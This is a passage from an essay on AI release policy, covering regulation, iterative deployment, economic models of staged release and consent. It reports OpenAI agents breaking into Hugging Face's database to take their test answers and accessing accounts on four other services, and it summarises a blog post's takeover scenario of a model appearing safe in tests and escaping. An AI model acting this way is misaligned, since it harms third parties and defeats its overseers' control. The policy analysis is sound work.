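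Export controls are much stronger than voluntary requests. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the Fable 5 order an escalation in the use of export controls against advanced AI models. The order makes it hard to take at face value the White House's statement that companies decide for themselves. The government did not require approval before launch, but it showed it could remove a product three days later without publishing its evidence. A cautious developer might reasonably feel pressure to comply even with a voluntary request.

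California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All developers covered by the law must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, but it cannot block a release on the grounds that the disclosed risks are too high. The threshold is based on computing operations rather than ability, so a dangerous model that was trained efficiently could fall below it.

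The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that weakened it and brought it close to California's law. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Of the three laws, only the EU AI Act explicitly allows a regulator to hold back a model. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They do not need approval before launch, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. These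 powers come closer to what Anthropic asked for in June than anything in American law, although the Commission would usually act after release.

None of these rules was designed for somebody who publishes agent software without training a model. The EU exempts free and open source AI systems unless they have a high-risk or prohibited use or fall under its transparency rules. The state laws apply only to developers of very large models. Peter Steinberger could still publish OpenClaw without notifying any of these authorities. Governments have more influence over the hosted models that such software uses, as the Fable 5 order showed.

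## Can early release be the safer choice?

A release is early if someone who weighed all its effects would have waited, so an early release can never be the best choice overall. But a release that looks hasty may not be early, because waiting has dangers too. OpenAI makes this argument for its own products, and some people who fear that AI could take over the world make it for different reasons.

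### What developers learn from use

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and uses what it learns from each release to make the next one safer. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) traces this strategy to the company's worry about GPT-2, though he now thinks that worry was misplaced. He also argues that society has to face each new level of capability and adapt to it, which takes time.

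The less often a company releases models, the more people have to adapt to at once. If it releases every six months instead of every month, each release brings six months of improvement instead of one. Delaying every monthly release by six months wouldn't make each change larger, but people would know less about what the company already has.

There is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. When a limited number of staff used it, it took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of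 the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

But the users in this example were OpenAI's own employees. The company learned all this without releasing the model to anyone else, so the episode is better evidence for small-scale trials than for public release.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases its case for early release on the assumption that AI progress is steady. Developers can then learn from each system about the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If progress instead came in one sudden jump, lessons from today's systems would be of little use for the dangerous one, and extreme caution would make sense. OpenAI's earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* also said that people should work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

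Both assumptions look weaker than they did. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that Altman said his reaction after the Hugging Face break-in was "we're in a different league now", and that he pointed to faster improvement from one model to the next. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. This is very different from releasing a system to find out what goes wrong, though the proposal concerns building more capable models and not launching products.

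### Learning and reversibility

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models when a society should use a technology in order to learn about it. Unlike the developers in Choi and colleagues' model, the decision-maker counts everyone's gains and losses when choosing how widely people will use an AI system in each of two periods. Use brings a benefit b, but if the system is harmful, it also causes a larger damage d. Wider use in the first period is more likely to reveal any harm, with a 50% chance if half the population uses the system and certainty if everyone does.

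In an invented example, the benefit is 1, the damage is 3.5, the system has a 30% chance of being harmful, and both periods count equally. In a single period, use by everyone has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 3.5 = −0.05, so a society that could not learn anything would never release the system. The table gives the expected value over both periods if the society can learn.

| What society does in the first period | If it can withdraw the system later | If it cannot |
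|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Releases to half the population | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Releases to everyone | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| Only tests, catching half of harmful systems | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Society should release the system to everyone if it can withdraw it later. Society expects to lose 0.05 in the first period, but it then knows for certain whether the system is safe and has a 70% chance of getting the full benefit in the second. If it cannot withdraw the system, a full release brings the same expected loss in both periods.

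Releasing the system to half the population is slightly better than no release, even if nobody can reverse it. Society expects to lose 0.025 in the first period. There is a 15% chance that harm then shows, in which case half the population remains on a harmful system and society loses 1.25. Otherwise, the chance that the system is harmful falls to about 18%, and extending it to everyone is worth 0.38. Weighted by probability, the total is 0.11.

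If a release is irreversible, waiting for test results is better than a release of any size, even when the tests catch only 22% of harmful systems. If society can withdraw the system, the tests would have to catch about 93% for waiting to be better than releasing it to everyone immediately.

Gans also finds that the chance to learn makes optimists more careful. If the risk in this example were 20%, a society that expected to learn nothing would release the system to everyone. If it could learn, but not reverse the release, it would do slightly better by starting with 80% of the population.

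Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a much more cautious conclusion, largely because they assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In their example, AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the industries using AI by then could not switch back. The best course is for industries to adopt AI gradually over about 40 years, or nearly 60 if the technology improves faster, because a more capable technology does more damage and society loses less by waiting when growth will be rapid later.

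Those figures should not be used as a timetable for AI agents. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use may help people learn, and many faults in agents were discovered within weeks of release. But their result that companies adopt too quickly when they pay for only part of the damage does not depend on the exact figures.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They assume that nobody can reverse the technology's spread and that the company cares less about the harm than the public does. Judged by its worst case, the regulator's best policy is to cap how far the company may expand in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. The company may expand more slowly than the cap allows, because if a company that ignores part of the harm still prefers to wait, the public has at least as much reason to. For an agent, such a policy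 would resemble a staged release in which the company could not raise the limit on the number of users by itself.

In practice, releasing an agent is only partly reversible. A company can switch off a hosted agent, but it cannot recall the messages the agent has sent or the private data it has leaked. A product is also harder to withdraw once people depend on it. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed students' learning.

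### The gap between companies and the public

AI companies use their best models before anyone else does. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it (*Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, 2025). Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in late February 2026, about six weeks before the company's partners got it (*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). The gap may grow, because a model that speeds up AI research would also help any competitor who could buy it. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view on this in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release.

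*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on the blog AI Futures Notes, argues that safety measures which delay release can make this gap more dangerous. Its reasoning runs as follows:

1. A company uses a new AI internally to do much of the work of building a more capable successor.
2. If the first AI has goals of its own, or serves only a few people, the successor is likely to have the same goals or serve the same people.
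3. Once the successor is capable enough to take over, keeping it from the public will probably fail. It may appear safe in tests, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape. Competition will also push the company to release it.
4. The best time to intervene is therefore before the internal use in step 1, and a delay that affects only public release comes too late.

Delaying release also means that fewer people see what AI can do, so governments and the public react more slowly. Power stays with the few who have access, and outside researchers have only weaker models to study and work with. The post recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. For models close to automating AI research, it favors releasing them publicly before the company uses them for its own research.

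The post calls its recommendation tentative and says it could easily change. On misuse, it concludes that delaying release probably helps in the short term, has an unclear effect over the next few years, and probably hurts in the long run. According to the post, biological weapons are harder to defend against than hacking, but refusing dangerous biology requests hinders defenders less than refusing hacking requests does.

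According to the post, the biggest drawback of release is plausibly that it speeds up rivals' progress. Rivals can use a released model to do their research or train their own models on its answers. That shortens everyone's timetable and leaves the leader less room to slow down. The post includes a guess that the benefits of release are larger, but no estimate of either.

The part about takeover is speculative, but some of the argument does not depend on it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies often fix a public product when outsiders notice a problem, and outsiders cannot notice problems in a system they never see. This is a good reason to let outsiders examine internal systems, but a weaker reason to release them, because a company can sell a reduced version and keep the full one for itself, as one researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views*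 expected. The post argues, however, that giving access only to a select group misses most of the benefits of release, since the wider public would still not see what AI can do.

By November 2026, Anthropic had moved some way towards the post's advice, with its delay in training and its 14-day wait before using new models for research. Amodei said the wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But the wait doesn't require Anthropic to release a model before using it for research.

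The argument barely applies to most agents people can install today. OpenClaw ran on models that the public already had, so delaying it would not have widened the gap.

### Harm before release, and access for defenders

The Hugging Face break-in showed that a company can do serious harm without releasing anything. OpenAI's agents took the answers to their own test from Hugging Face's database and got into accounts on four other services. OpenAI (2026) says that two models were involved, both with safeguards reduced for the test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was public by the time Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The other was a more capable model that OpenAI never intended to release.

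A longer wait before release would therefore have had no effect on the more capable model. An earlier release would not have helped either, because the company would still have wanted to measure what its models could do without safeguards. Better isolation, or stopping the test after the June warning, might have prevented the break-in. Alan Chan of GovAI said that models inside AI companies have not necessarily had much safety testing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

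The incident also weakens one of the post's objections to liability. The concern was that making companies pay for harm would delay public release without affecting internal use, because internal use does no direct harm. Within weeks, internal use had directly harmed Hugging Face, so a liability rule could cover it.

Many people drew a different lesson, that defenders need broader access to AI models. Hugging Face had begun to contain the attack with open-source models before OpenAI got in touch. Fortune had earlier reported that it turned to a Chinese model because safeguards on American ones got in the way. Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

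A defender with a weaker model is at a disadvantage, because a defender has to protect the whole system and an attacker needs to find only one weakness. But releasing a model to everyone also gives it to attackers, and developers usually guard against them with the kind of safeguard that hindered Hugging Face. Gated access can give defenders more than public release does, because a developer can lift some of the safeguards for people it has vetted. After the attack, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its own programme of this kind.

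That was too late for the attack itself. Gated access works only if defenders get it before they need it, but a small company may not know that it is a target, and vetting every such company would be slow. Even so, defenders' needs seem a better reason to open gated access quickly and widely than to skip it. Project Glasswing's partners found thousands of flaws without a public release.

### People who never agreed to the risk

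In October 2026 Altman told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Republic World's *Accept Some Bad Things* reports that he said people would do far more good than harm with AI, and that letting a single company hold it and hand out the benefits would be "a completely unacceptable trade-off". Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* collects the angry responses. The most useful was from the pollster Adam Carlson, who objected that Altman had not said which bad things he meant.

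Altman may be right about the total, but the people who gain from an agent are often not the people it hurts. A stranger who receives an agent's messages, unlike the person who installed it, has not chosen to take a risk. Altman wrote in April that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes and not be "just made by AI labs", but companies still decide on most releases alone.

A developer cannot get consent from everyone a release might affect, and giving each outsider a veto would block nearly every useful product. Waiting also imposes risks on people who did not choose them. If the US government had held back the Salk vaccine for a year, children would have caught polio in the meantime without having agreed to the delay. Keeping a system inside the company does not remove the problem of consent either, since Hugging Face never consented to OpenAI's test.

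Consent therefore can't settle whether to release an agent, but it affects what a developer owes outsiders. At a minimum, outsiders should be able to recognise an agent, refuse to deal with it and get compensation if it harms them. Amazon could block Muse from its shop, but a person who appears in a Muse user's photographs has no comparable way to refuse.

### Four questions to ask about a release

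Someone who hears that a system must come out now so that its developer can learn from it can ask:

- **Can the developer undo it?** This includes the effects of the release as well as access to the system.
- **Who would suffer if it went wrong?** Harm to willing users is easier to justify than harm to outsiders.
- **What would the developer learn?** It should be able to name the uncertainty, say how soon use would resolve it, and say what result would make it stop.
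- **Could tests or a smaller release teach the same thing?** If so, the need to learn does not justify a public release.

For the most capable models, the value of a delay also depends on how the company uses the model before release. A delay is worth less if staff are already using it to build the next one.

Imagine an agent that arranges repairs for landlords by writing to their tenants. The developer runs it on its own servers and could switch it off within minutes, but could not recall a message that told a tenant to let a stranger in. The tenants, who would bear much of the risk, did not choose the agent. The developer says it needs to learn how tenants respond to unexpected requests, which laboratory tests probably can't show. It could learn most of this from a month's trial with fifty landlords whose tenants had agreed to take part, so it should run that trial before a wider release.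 The case for a trial would be stronger still if the developer planned to publish the agent as open weights.
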